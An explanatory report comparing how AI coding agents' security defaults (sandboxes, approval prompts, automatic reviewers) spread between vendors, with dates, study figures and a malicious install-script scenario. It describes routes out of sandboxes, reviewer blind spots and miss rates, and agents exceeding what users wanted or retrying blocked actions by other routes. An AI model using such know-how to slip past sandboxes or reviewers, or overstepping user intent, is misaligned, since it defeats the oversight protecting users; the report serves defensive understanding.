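# How security defaults for AI agent tools spread, or fail to spread, between vendors

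## What is a security default, and what does it mean for one to spread?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's behalf. Widely used examples include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Because a coding agent runs on the developer's own computer, it can in principle do anything the developer's account can do there, from renaming a file to uploading a password. Vendors ship these tools with settings that limit what the agent can do, and a security default is the protection a user gets without changing any of those settings.

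In 1975, decades before AI agent tools existed, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued that a system should deny access by default and specify the conditions that permit it, a principle they called fail-safe defaults. *SoK* (Ruohonen, 2024), a review of 148 papers on the subject, describes two rules that engineers have since added, which are to leave risky functions off until someone needs them and to turn protections on by default.

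When one vendor tightens a default, the change protects only that vendor's users. The default spreads when a rival gives its users the same protection without their having to ask for it.

### One session, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to update an outdated library in a web project and repair whatever breaks.

The agent starts by opening the project folder, which can hold instructions and settings that a stranger may have written. Workspace trust is a check that stops a project's own configuration from running code until the user says the folder is trusted. Vendors add similar but narrower rules. For instance, Anthropic designed Claude Code so that a settings file inside the project cannot start a session in the mode that skips most questions to the user. The agent can usually read the source code without permission, but may need permission to read elsewhere on the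 disk, where login keys are often stored.

Next the agent edits a file. What happens depends on the permission mode, the setting that determines which actions run freely, which ones a program or person reviews, and which need the user's approval. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user sees an approval prompt, which asks for permission before the agent acts. In its auto mode, edits inside the project run freely.

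Then the agent runs a command to install the new version of the library. The permission mode again determines whether the command starts at once, waits for the user, or goes to an automatic reviewer, a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user (Anthropic calls this auto mode, and OpenAI calls it Auto-review). Once the command is running, a separate control, the sandbox, limits which files and network addresses it can reach. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces these limits. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, programs that the agent launches, such as package managers and test runners, inherit the same limits.

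Two defaults at this step belong to the package manager, not the agent. One is whether it automatically runs install scripts, which are code in a software package that runs when someone installs it. The other is whether it applies a release cooldown, a rule that refuses package versions published less than a set time ago, on the theory that other people will have noticed a malicious release by then. These defaults matter here because Claude Code's automatic reviewer, by default, lets the agent install packages that the project already lists. If an attacker has taken over one of those packages, the reviewer may well approve the installation, leaving the package manager's settings as the next protection.

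Finally, the agent contacts the network, at least to download the library. In Claude Code's auto mode, a sandboxed command starts with no network access. The agent lists the addresses the command needs, the reviewer judges them along with the command, and if it approves, only that command can reach them. An agent can also reach outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such connections. The limits on shell commands may not apply to these connections. Anthropic advises users who want MCP servers inside the same boundary to run all of Claude Code in a container or similar wrapper.

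### Sandboxes and approval prompts

Approval prompts and sandboxes both reduce what an agent can do unsupervised, so people often confuse them. With an approval prompt, a person judges a single action before it happens. A sandbox sets in advance what a program can touch, and the operating system blocks everything else without anyone's approval.

Prompts and sandboxes also fail in different ways. A prompt fails when the person approves the wrong thing, which is common. Microsoft's data, reported in Fathi's *User Account Control*, showed that people approved 89% of the permission pop-ups in Windows Vista. A sandbox doesn't depend on a person's attention, but it can't judge whether an action is sensible, so a command that is allowed to write to the project folder may also be able to wipe it. A sandbox also protects only while it is running. As of May 2026, according to Anthropic's documentation,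 if Claude Code's sandbox could not start because a component was missing, the tool showed a warning and ran commands without it, unless the user had chosen a stricter setting. Saltzer and Schroeder would have wanted the tool to block the commands unless the user had chosen to allow them without a sandbox.

In its standard local setup, Codex does routine work inside the sandbox without prompting the user, and prompts only when a task needs to cross the sandbox boundary. So a single product has at least two defaults to compare, the boundary and the rule for prompting, and a vendor can tighten one while loosening the other.

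### Why defaults matter more than options

A vendor can answer almost any security complaint by adding an optional setting, but this does little to improve security. The best evidence comes from Microsoft's business accounts. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and Microsoft estimated from its telemetry that it could stop more than 99.9% of account takeovers in organisations. Microsoft had offered it since 2014 and promoted it heavily, but Weinert (2020), in *Introducing security defaults*, reported that on the most optimistic measure only about 9% of organisational users ever encountered it. Microsoft then turned it on by default for more than 60,000 new customer organisations. A few hundred opted out, mostly to use a more configurable security product.

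This was not a controlled experiment. The 9% is a share of users, while the opt-outs are counted by organisation, and new customers have no old habits to change or old software that the protection could break. But the gap is far too large for those differences to explain, and it held up at scale. Microsoft later reported that 94% of the 20 million customers on its free tier kept the protection.

Developers behave much the same, though they might be expected to know better. The code-hosting service GitHub runs automated jobs called workflows, and each one receives a temporary credential for the repository it works on. GitHub (2021) gave owners a setting to make that credential read-only, but left full read and write access as the default. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) examined 447,238 workflows in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* and found that 99.8% had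 write access. Some of those workflows may be older than the setting, so the figure probably overstates how many developers saw the setting and chose not to use it.

Later samples are less extreme. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of workflows still declared no permissions of their own. Madatha's *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found a similar result, with declarations in about a third. Madatha also looked at 6,145 configuration files for coding agents in public repositories and found that fewer than 1% set any permission limits. Madatha concedes that this figure is uncertain, because the search software was fragile and found only 31 genuine cases. Developers can also keep their limits in a personal settings file that never reaches a public repository. Even so, the great majority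 of shared configuration files appear to leave permissions at the vendor's defaults.

People leave settings alone partly because they read a default as advice. In *Understanding User Awareness and Behaviors Concerning Encrypted DNS Settings* (2022), researchers showed participants browser menus for a privacy feature that hides which sites a person looks up, and 71.7% kept the setting they found. Many explained that the developers must have recommended it, or that they themselves did not know what it did. Only half kept the default in the menu taken from Opera, the one browser that shipped with the feature off. Ruohonen is cautious about such explanations because most claims in the literature about why users keep defaults are speculative, and one study of home wireless networks found that people often changed them.

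Users do abandon defaults that keep interrupting them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether. Multi-factor authentication interrupts people mostly when they sign in from a new device, whereas a coding agent in a strict mode can interrupt them dozens of times in an afternoon. A sandbox that doesn't interrupt users seems much more likely to last as a default than a prompt, although none of these studies compared the two directly.

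### Three stages and a lag

"Vendor B has it too" can mean several things, so it helps to fix the terms. A hardening feature is a product change that removes or narrows a way to cause harm. Vendors adopt one in stages:

- **Available**: the user can switch the feature on.
- **On by default**: the feature is on unless the user switches it off.
- **Enforced**: the user cannot switch it off.

GitHub's credential went through all of these stages. The read-only option became available in April 2021. About 21 months later, in February 2023, GitHub (2023) made it the default for new organisations and for new repositories in personal accounts. Existing ones kept their settings, so two repositories with identical workflow files can still run with different permissions depending on when they were created. Throughout, GitHub enforced read-only access for changes that outsiders proposed from their own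 public copies of a project, whatever the owner had chosen.

Adoption lag is the time between one vendor reaching a stage of adoption and a rival reaching the same stage. For example, by August 2022, when Koishybayev and colleagues published their comparison, GitHub's competitor GitLab already withheld write access by default from automated jobs on code that it hosted. GitHub did the same for new customers six months later. The lag at the "on by default" stage was therefore at least six months, and longer if GitLab had adopted its rule before August 2022.

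Requiring the same stage prevents a common mistake. In May 2026, both Claude Code's command-line version and Cursor's desktop editor had a sandbox, and a feature comparison would have marked both as having one. But Plaskett (2026) found in *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* that the sandbox was off by default in the Claude Code command line and on by default in Cursor on macOS.

Each stage also has to be tied to a particular group of users. Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, left large enterprises and customers of cloud resellers to opt in, and extended it to every plan in a later version. Organisations that use its health-privacy configuration still start in Manual mode, so no single date for "Anthropic's default" is right for every user. The most useful date is usually when a new, ordinary user first gets the protection,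 with the exceptions stated alongside.

### Four routes between vendors

Defaults can pass from one vendor to another in four main ways.

- User requests: customers ask a vendor to match what a rival already does, often in a public issue tracker.
- Standards bodies and shared code: several vendors adopt one specification or build on one component, so that a single decision reaches many products. The AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the US standards agency NIST launched in February 2026, is an attempt at this for agents.
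- Government pledges and laws: a government persuades vendors to promise safer settings, or requires them.
- Incidents: an attack or accident makes the old default embarrassing or expensive, as the Mirai network of hijacked household devices did in 2016 for factory-set passwords.

### What the dates can and cannot show

Listing these routes is easier than sorting real changes into them. Only a handful of companies make widely used coding agents, and the older parallels in package managers, browsers and cloud services add perhaps a few dozen cases. One vendor that adopts a default unusually quickly can shift any average, so patterns across the cases deserve more weight than the typical number of months a default takes to spread.

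Vendors also act for several reasons at once. A company may change a setting in response to user requests, a recent breach and a new regulation, and a rival's move may determine only the timing. Some defaults are similar without any copying. Codex, Claude Code and Cursor all build their macOS sandboxes on Seatbelt, which Apple supplies with the operating system, and engineers who face the same problem with the same tools often reach the same answer. Plaskett also found that a flaw in one agent often turned up in another because the designers had made similar choices.

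Release notes are better evidence of when a default changed than of why. In its 2023 notice, GitHub gave the date, listed exactly which customers the change covered, and called the old default too permissive. But the default had been equally permissive in 2021, so this does not explain why GitHub changed it when it did. Koishybayev and colleagues published their study between the two dates and had reported their findings to GitHub's security team. The study may have prompted the change, but GitHub named no trigger, and the sequence alone cannot establish one. Anthropic gave far more detail about its August 2026 change, including test results and customer stories, but it was promoting its own product and included a comparison in which a competitor did worse.

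The records of when defaults changed also have gaps. Anthropic's documentation dates many changes by version number, which researchers must then match to release dates, and the company can switch auto mode off from its own servers without releasing anything. The gap most likely to mislead is the missing data on vendors that have never adopted a protection. They publish no note about it, and their lag is still growing, so averaging only the dated changes makes defaults seem to spread faster than they do.

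## Which coding agents run in a sandbox by default?

By October 2026, Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot all had a built-in sandbox, but only Codex and Cursor turned it on by default for new users. In Claude Code and Copilot, the user or an employer's administrator had to turn it on. The four also differed a good deal in what they blocked. Copilot's sandbox had the tightest limits on which files a command could read, but the loosest on where the command could send them.

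### How a local sandbox works

A local sandbox runs on the user's own machine and usually confines one command at a time. Before the agent runs a command, such as a project's tests, the coding tool creates a policy that lists the folders the command may change, the files it may read and the network addresses it may contact. Cursor builds this policy from the project's settings, any administrator rules and a file in which the user lists things the agent should not see, as Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland explain in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*. The tool then starts the command through a sandboxing feature of the operating system, which enforces the policy. If the command tries to open a file or connection that the policy doesn't allow, the operating system blocks the attempt and returns an error.

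The sandbox is valuable mostly because these limits also apply to every program that the command starts. When a user approves `npm test`, the test runner may launch dozens of other programs, some from packages that nobody on the project has read. The sandbox limits all of those programs, even though the approval prompt gives the user no information about them.

The four vendors' sandboxes generally let commands change files in the project folder and in temporary folders, and little else, but they differ over a few sensitive places inside the project. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists the hidden folder where the version-control program Git keeps the project's records as read-only in Codex, along with the folders that hold settings for agents. Copilot leaves the Git folder writable, so its agent can record changes without leaving the sandbox.

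Codex blocks network access by default. Claude Code blocks a command's direct access but lets it connect through a proxy, a program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each requested domain against a list of permitted ones and asks the user about any new domain.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. If an attacker takes control of an agent that has file limits but an open network, the agent can send out any secret it can read. If the compromised agent instead has network limits but can write anywhere, it can change the machine in ways that let it escape the sandbox, including the network limits.

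Copilot also hides login credentials from commands in its sandbox. The commands receive a placeholder instead of the user's Git or GitHub credential, and a local proxy swaps in the real one only when the request goes to an approved address. According to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, users can extend this protection to other environment variables (named values that programs read when they start), but it does not hide secrets in ordinary files.

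### What stays outside, and how a command gets out

*Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German comparison for developers, found that all four products run part of the agent outside the sandbox. Claude Code sandboxes only shell commands. Its tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead, and Anthropic warns that local MCP servers and hooks (commands the user has set to run at certain moments) have the user's full access. Copilot's first preview also isolated only shell commands, but by late 2026 its command-line version ran MCP servers and language servers (background programs that check code for errors) inside the sandbox by default as well. Security research in 2026, including Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, found weaknesses where sandboxes meet trusted programs outside them.

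Each product also has an official way to run commands outside the sandbox, because some legitimate commands cannot work inside it. When the sandbox blocks a command in Claude Code, the agent may ask to run it again without the sandbox. The user decides in Manual mode, and an automatic reviewer decides in auto mode. If the user once allowed that type of command to run without a prompt, that permission also covers the retry, which can then happen without anyone noticing. Copilot and Cursor offer similar retries, and Codex asks for approval.

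None of the four stops an ordinary user from switching off the sandbox. Administrators can come closer to enforcing it, because Anthropic and GitHub both let an organisation require the sandbox and forbid the retry. In earlier versions of Claude Code, a project's settings file could restore the retry after the user had forbidden it, but a 2026 update prevents this.

When its sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without one unless the user has set it to exit instead. It behaved this way in May 2026 and still did in October. In the Copilot app, according to GitHub (2026), a command that the operating system cannot sandbox as requested fails with an error. Copilot is therefore stricter on this point, although its users have to turn the sandbox on first.

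### Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp

Vendors mostly block commands using features built into each operating system rather than their own code, and those features vary a lot between systems.

On macOS, all four use Seatbelt. A tool gives Seatbelt a profile in its own policy language, and Seatbelt applies the profile to the command and everything the command starts. Apple introduced Seatbelt in 2007 and deprecated it in 2016, so it discourages new uses and could remove it, but Chrome and other major programs still depend on it. Betts and colleagues considered three alternatives for Cursor. Apple's App Sandbox, designed for App Store programs, would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. Containers would have limited users to Linux programs, and virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory.

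On Linux, coding agents can build a sandbox from several components. Landlock, a feature of the kernel (the core of the operating system), restricts which files a program can reach. Seccomp, also in the kernel, blocks chosen system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. Bubblewrap, a small program, gives a command a restricted view of the file system without needing administrator rights. Cursor combines Landlock with seccomp and falls back on bubblewrap. Codex uses bubblewrap with seccomp, and Claude Code uses bubblewrap with optional seccomp. The choice of components matters less to users than the installation work. Bubblewrap may be missing from the machine, and on Ubuntu 24.04 and later a security policy can stop it from working until the user adds a profile.

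Windows was the hardest operating system to sandbox. Betts and colleagues reported that its sandboxing features mostly suited browsers and did not support general developer tools, so Cursor runs its Linux sandbox inside WSL2, Microsoft's way of running Linux on Windows. Claude Code also depends on WSL2. OpenAI built its own sandbox. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, OpenAI engineer Wiesen recalls that when he joined the team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or give Codex full access. According to InfoQ (2026), OpenAI later redesigned its sandbox to run commands under separate Windows accounts, with firewall rules to control whether they can reach the network. OpenAI keeps a simpler version as a fallback that runs commands under a restricted form of the user's own account.

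Copilot relies on MXC, a Microsoft component that translates one policy into each operating system's own controls. On Windows, it needs a recent release of Windows 11 with particular updates. Cornelißen found its network protection weaker on Windows than on macOS or Linux, because on Windows it depends on programs respecting the proxy settings.

### How a virtual machine differs

In any of these local sandboxes, commands still run on the user's operating system, which blocks some of their requests. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, file system and list of running programs. A command inside it cannot access the user's files unless someone has connected a folder to the virtual machine.

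Anthropic accepted the extra overhead of a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, because it assumed that a typical office worker, unlike a developer, cannot judge a shell command in an approval prompt. Cowork therefore needed a boundary with no exceptions for users to approve. Its first version ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine and, unlike Claude Code, had no outside program that could let a command out.

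When the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork became unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program out and kept only code execution inside. Corporate security teams also complained that their software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. A local sandbox avoids both problems and adds little delay, which probably explains why all four coding agents use one for work on the developer's own machine. Copilot and Codex can also run the agent on remote servers, where it has no access to the user's computer. GitHub charges for remote runs by use but includes the local sandbox in the ordinary subscription.

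### When each vendor added a sandbox

OpenAI was the first of the four. It released Codex's command-line version as open-source software on 16 April 2025, and *openai/codex* (Willison, 2025) quoted the main prompt, which told the model it was working inside a sandbox. But the sandbox did little for an ordinary user's session at first. Under the default setting in OpenAI's early instructions, called Suggest, the agent could read the project's files but had to ask before editing anything or running almost any command. The sandbox, with the network off, supported an optional mode that removed the approvals.

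By 27 August 2025, OpenAI had turned Codex's sandbox on by default, less than four and a half months after making it available. OpenAI's *Sandbox & approvals* (2025) describes a new default setting, Auto, in which Codex edits files and runs commands in the project without asking, but needs approval to go outside the project or use the network. The change gave the agent more freedom and loosened security in that users reviewed far fewer actions, but it also tightened security because the operating system now limited what those actions could do.

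By October 2025, Codex switched a session to Auto only after the user marked the folder as trusted (OpenAI, 2025). In mid-2026, it recommended Auto for folders under version control, where the user can more easily undo the agent's edits, and a read-only mode elsewhere. Windows users waited longer for any sandbox. According to Gadget Hacks, a technology site, OpenAI merged an early Windows version in late October 2025.

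Google's Gemini CLI, also open source, came out in June 2025 with a sandbox that the user had to request.

Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025 as a research preview, and users had to switch it on by typing `/sandbox`. A year later the sandbox had gained many settings, including separate controls for credentials and a strict mode that forbids retries outside it, but it was still off by default.

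Cursor introduced its macOS sandbox in version 2.0, released at the end of October 2025, and added Linux and Windows versions within months. Plaskett's comparison confirms that the sandbox was on by default on macOS by May 2026. Cursor's *Run Modes* lists later changes by date. On 22 May 2026 Cursor stopped offering new users the mode that asked about every action. A week later it made Auto-review the recommended default. This mode runs shell commands in the sandbox where possible and sends most other calls to an automatic reviewer. On 1 October 2026 Cursor added a mode that asks before the agent reads files outside the project, but kept the old, more permissive rule as the default.

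GitHub came last, opening a public preview of local sandboxes for Copilot's command-line version on 2 June 2026 and extending it to the Copilot app in September. On 7 October GitHub (2026) declared it ready for general use in the command-line version, the app and some sessions in the VS Code editor. Between the preview and the general release, GitHub (2026) let companies that use Copilot in the JetBrains code editors impose and lock sandbox settings. Users of those editors saw no sandbox settings unless their organisation had enabled a preview feature or set a sandbox rule.

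According to its documentation, the command-line version of Devin, Cognition's coding agent, runs in a sandbox only if the user requests it or an administrator makes it compulsory for everyone. The sandbox does not support Windows, so in an organisation that requires it, Windows users cannot run the command-line version at all.

Claude Code and Cursor offered a sandbox about six months after Codex did, and Copilot about thirteen and a half months after. Cursor's sandbox was on by default by May 2026, about nine months after OpenAI documented the same change in Codex. Claude Code and Copilot had still not made that change by October 2026, more than thirteen months after Codex. A comparison of available features would miss that only Codex and Cursor sandboxed the agent for users who never open the settings.

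### The defaults in late 2026

The table shows the defaults for a new individual user, based mainly on the vendors' documentation. For Claude Code and Copilot, the network and file columns apply only after the user turns on the sandbox.

| Agent | On by default? | Network inside the sandbox | Files a sandboxed command can read | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Yes | Off | Broad, on Windows at least | Own native sandbox |
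| Cursor | Yes, in Auto-review | Blocked, except for a built-in list of developer sites | Most of the machine, except protected files | Through WSL2 |
| Claude Code | No | Blocked until someone approves the domain | Almost the whole machine | Through WSL2 |
| Copilot (command line) | No | Internet on, local network off | The project, its repository, and selected system and tool folders | Windows 11 with recent updates |

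Cornelißen's comparison, dated 8 October 2026, gives the same information about which sandboxes are on by default and which systems they support. It also relies on the vendors' documentation, so it confirms what the vendors state but not how the sandboxes behave.

Copilot's command-line version and app store their sandbox settings separately. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* lists local network access as off by default in the command-line version and on in the app. Among other things, that setting affects whether a command can connect to a test copy of a website running on the user's machine.

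Vendors have done the least to restrict reading. Claude Code's sandbox restricts writing by default but lets a command read nearly everything. Cornelißen notes that Anthropic's own examples of readable files include login keys for remote servers and cloud accounts. Gadget Hacks made a similar complaint about Codex on Windows after OpenAI redesigned the sandbox there. Broad read access is convenient because compilers and other tools read from all over the disk. If the network limit works, a secret that a command has read cannot leave the machine, so protecting secrets depends heavily on that limit.

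### One install script, four defaults

Suppose an attacker has taken over a package that a project already uses. The new version's install script reads a cloud login key from the user's home directory and tries to send it to a server nobody on the project knows. The user, who has never changed a setting, asks the agent to update the project's packages, and the package manager runs install scripts without asking.

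In Codex, the installation hits the network limit before the install script runs, because the package manager has to download the new version. Codex then asks the user for approval. If the user refuses, the script never runs. If the user agrees, the approval covers the whole command, including the install script, and by default Codex doesn't filter which addresses a command with network access can contact, so the script can probably send the key. The approval prompt gives the user one clear chance to stop the attack, but it is about installing packages, which the user has just asked for. If the new version is already stored on the machine, the package manager may be able to install it offline, and then the script's attempt to send the key fails without the user having to decide anything. Codex's cloud version avoids this approval step by downloading packages in a setup phase with network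 access, after which the agent works offline by default.

In Cursor, the installation runs in the sandbox without a prompt. Cursor's built-in list of permitted sites includes the main package registries, so the download works. The script can probably read the key, because Cursor lets commands read files outside the project by default. The unknown server isn't on the list, so the connection fails and the key stays on the machine. If the blocked connection makes the installation fail, the agent can ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, and the automatic reviewer then has to judge whether that is safe.

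Claude Code is not running a sandbox. In Manual mode, the user sees a prompt about installing packages. In auto mode, the starting mode for individual subscribers since August 2026, the reviewer by default allows packages that the project already lists, including this one. In both modes, once the script runs, it has the user's full access and can send the key.

Copilot's sandbox is also off by default. According to GitHub, commands the agent runs can reach the same files, networks and credentials as the user's account. If the user approves the installation, that approval also covers the script.

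If the Claude Code and Copilot users had turned their sandboxes on, both would probably have kept the key safe. Claude Code would let the script read the key but stop it from connecting to the server. In Manual mode it would ask the user about the unfamiliar domain, which would give the user a reason to be suspicious during a routine installation. In auto mode the script could reach only the addresses that the agent had listed for the command and the reviewer had approved. Copilot would let the script connect to the server but stop it from reading most of the home directory, so the script could send the key only if it was in one of the developer-tool folders that Copilot opens.

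The result changes if the script tries to steal a file in the project folder, such as a list of passwords for a test database, because all four sandboxes normally let commands read the project. Codex and Cursor still block the connection by default, and Claude Code with its sandbox on still asks the user for permission. Copilot's sandbox allows outbound internet access by default, so the script could send the file out. It could also send out the access tokens that package managers store, which Copilot makes readable so that installations work. GitHub explains that it chose the defaults to suit common tasks such as installing dependencies and pushing code, and it recommends restrictions for projects that don't need the network.

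### Fewer prompts

Vendors present the sandbox as a convenience as much as a protection. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, and Betts and colleagues at Cursor report that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

The two figures aren't comparable. Anthropic counted prompts, Cursor counted stops, and neither company published its method. Both were also promoting a feature. Cursor's sandbox users may have differed from the rest, since only about a third of requests on supported systems used the sandbox at the time. Still, sandboxing almost certainly reduces interruptions, because the products are built to skip the approval prompt when the sandbox is on. Claude Code's sandbox has two settings. In auto-allow, most sandboxed commands start without a prompt, even in Manual mode. The other setting applies the same limits to commands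 but keeps all the usual prompts, so a user who chose it would avoid almost none of them.

When Cursor's engineers tested the sandbox on their internal benchmark, the agent often repeated a blocked command without asking for wider access. The engineers rewrote the error messages to name the limit that had stopped the command and, in some cases, to suggest asking for more access. Agents then recovered from blocked commands far better, and Cursor released the sandbox to users gradually.

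### Why two vendors leave it off

If a sandbox both protects users and spares them prompts, leaving it off needs a reason. Anthropic and GitHub have offered little explanation. In its September notice about the Copilot app, GitHub says the sandbox is off and explains how to turn it on, and Anthropic does the same in its guide. But both companies document problems that could account for the choice.

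One reason not to turn sandboxes on by default is that they break things. Anthropic describes retrying outside the sandbox as a workaround for incompatible tools, and names common developer programs that need to write outside the project. GitHub warns that network restrictions can interfere with package installation and preview servers. A developer whose build fails on the first day may blame the agent rather than the sandbox. Another reason is uneven support across operating systems. Claude Code has no sandbox on Windows outside WSL2, and on Linux it needs extra packages, so turning it on for everyone would mean a different product on each system or a startup warning for many users. GitHub had a further reason, since its sandbox was a preview until October 2026.

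These are real difficulties, but OpenAI faced most of them and turned the sandbox on by default anyway. Codex also needs bubblewrap on Linux, and if it is missing, Codex uses a bundled helper and shows a warning. For months Codex had a sandbox on macOS and Linux but none on native Windows. OpenAI had the advantage of changing the default about four months after releasing the tool, when few people had built habits around the old one. GitHub may have been more reluctant to change Copilot's default because developers had used Copilot for years before it had a sandbox. That is a guess, but it fits how GitHub handled workflow credentials, where it changed the default only for new customers.

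When Anthropic changed Claude Code's defaults in August 2026, it changed the permission mode and left the sandbox off. In its clearest statement on the subject, Anthropic argues that safeguards in the model must compensate where limits on the agent's environment aren't available. It built auto mode for that purpose.

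## Why are approval prompts giving way to automatic reviewers?

At first, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask the user before it edited a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic considered this workable because most users were developers, who could read a shell command and judge the risk. Within weeks, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they answer more of them.

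During 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor each built an automatic reviewer that answers approval prompts in the user's place, and Anthropic and Cursor made theirs the default. Any reviewer is safer for someone who had switched the prompts off, but it may be less safe for someone who read every command.

### What users do with approval prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from roughly 93% in its earlier telemetry. This is limited evidence of carelessness, because most commands an agent proposes are harmless and even a very careful person would approve nearly all of them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives. It is more telling that users reject 39% of the plans Claude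 Code presents for whole tasks, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

The ways people avoid prompts are better evidence. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and many of the rules users write to avoid prompts are very broad. Anthropic found that 5% of command-line users allow any shell command and another 43% allow a language interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. About 62% had used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. A sizable minority allowed every command beginning with `python`, and one person's configuration always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks off.

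*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and traced 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31 cases, some of them among those 80, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

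Many developers say they often approve an agent's actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven kinds of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind this way. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Among people who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

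Respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents weren't more careful either. Of these respondents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without checking it, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Respondents who worked on safety-critical systems were also more lax than others on six of the seven kinds of action. But developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without checking.

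Wu and colleagues recruited participants through social media and a paid survey platform and did not aim for a representative sample. The answers are also self-reported, and people may be reluctant to admit carelessness, so the real rates could be higher.

### How an automatic reviewer decides

Suppose a user running Claude Code in auto mode asks it to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a code project. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks the ones that look old, and prepares a command to delete them.

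Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set, except that it suspends very broad ones, such as a rule that allows all Python commands, while auto mode is on. It then allows most reading and most edits inside the project without review, because the user can usually undo those edits. Nearly everything else, including this deletion, goes to the reviewer.

Claude Code's reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision and keeps hostile text in web pages and files from reaching the reviewer directly. The drawback is that the reviewer knows less. If the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, for example, the reviewer may not be able to tell whether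 the job belongs to the user.

The review has two passes. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first has flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the second pass cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

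In the branch example, the reviewer should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. By default, the reviewer trusts the project folder and the servers already linked to that folder, and treats everything else as external. It blocks downloading code and running it immediately, releasing software to production, overwriting shared history, and starting another agent without approvals or a sandbox. A user can lift many of these blocks in conversation, but only by giving specific permission. According to Anthropic, "you can force-push" is not enough, because the user has to name the branch, and the permission normally covers one action.

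Anthropic set a stricter rule for sending code or secrets outside. The reviewer should never approve it, even at the user's request, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Because the reviewer is a model, it can fail to enforce this rule. In Anthropic's tests, it missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In an automated run with no user present, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

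OpenAI and Cursor both put the reviewer after the sandbox. In Codex, it handles only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Of the seven it denied, the agent found a safer route for four and asked the user about three. OpenAI puts the overall reduction in stops at roughly 200-fold. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption.

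| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes to the reviewer | Most shell commands, network requests and outside tools | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | Calls that are neither pre-approved nor sandboxed |
| What it can consult | User messages and the agent's actions, without results | Shortened results as well, plus its own read-only queries | Files on the user's machine, which it can open and search |
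| After repeated blocks | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in total | Codex stops the task | The agent can ask the user |

Cursor's reviewer also follows plain-English instructions, and a project can include its own in a shared file. This helps a team that wants a review of every command that touches its cloud account. The file also appears to give an untrusted project some influence over the reviewer, unless a team administrator has set a central policy, which overrides the file.

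### The study of 1,053 testers

Approval rates cannot show whether people would stop a dangerous command, because nobody knows how many of the approved commands were dangerous. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled experiment. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

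The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Claude Code's reviewer blocked 937 (89%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only six that the reviewer had allowed. Adding a tester as a second check after the reviewer would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

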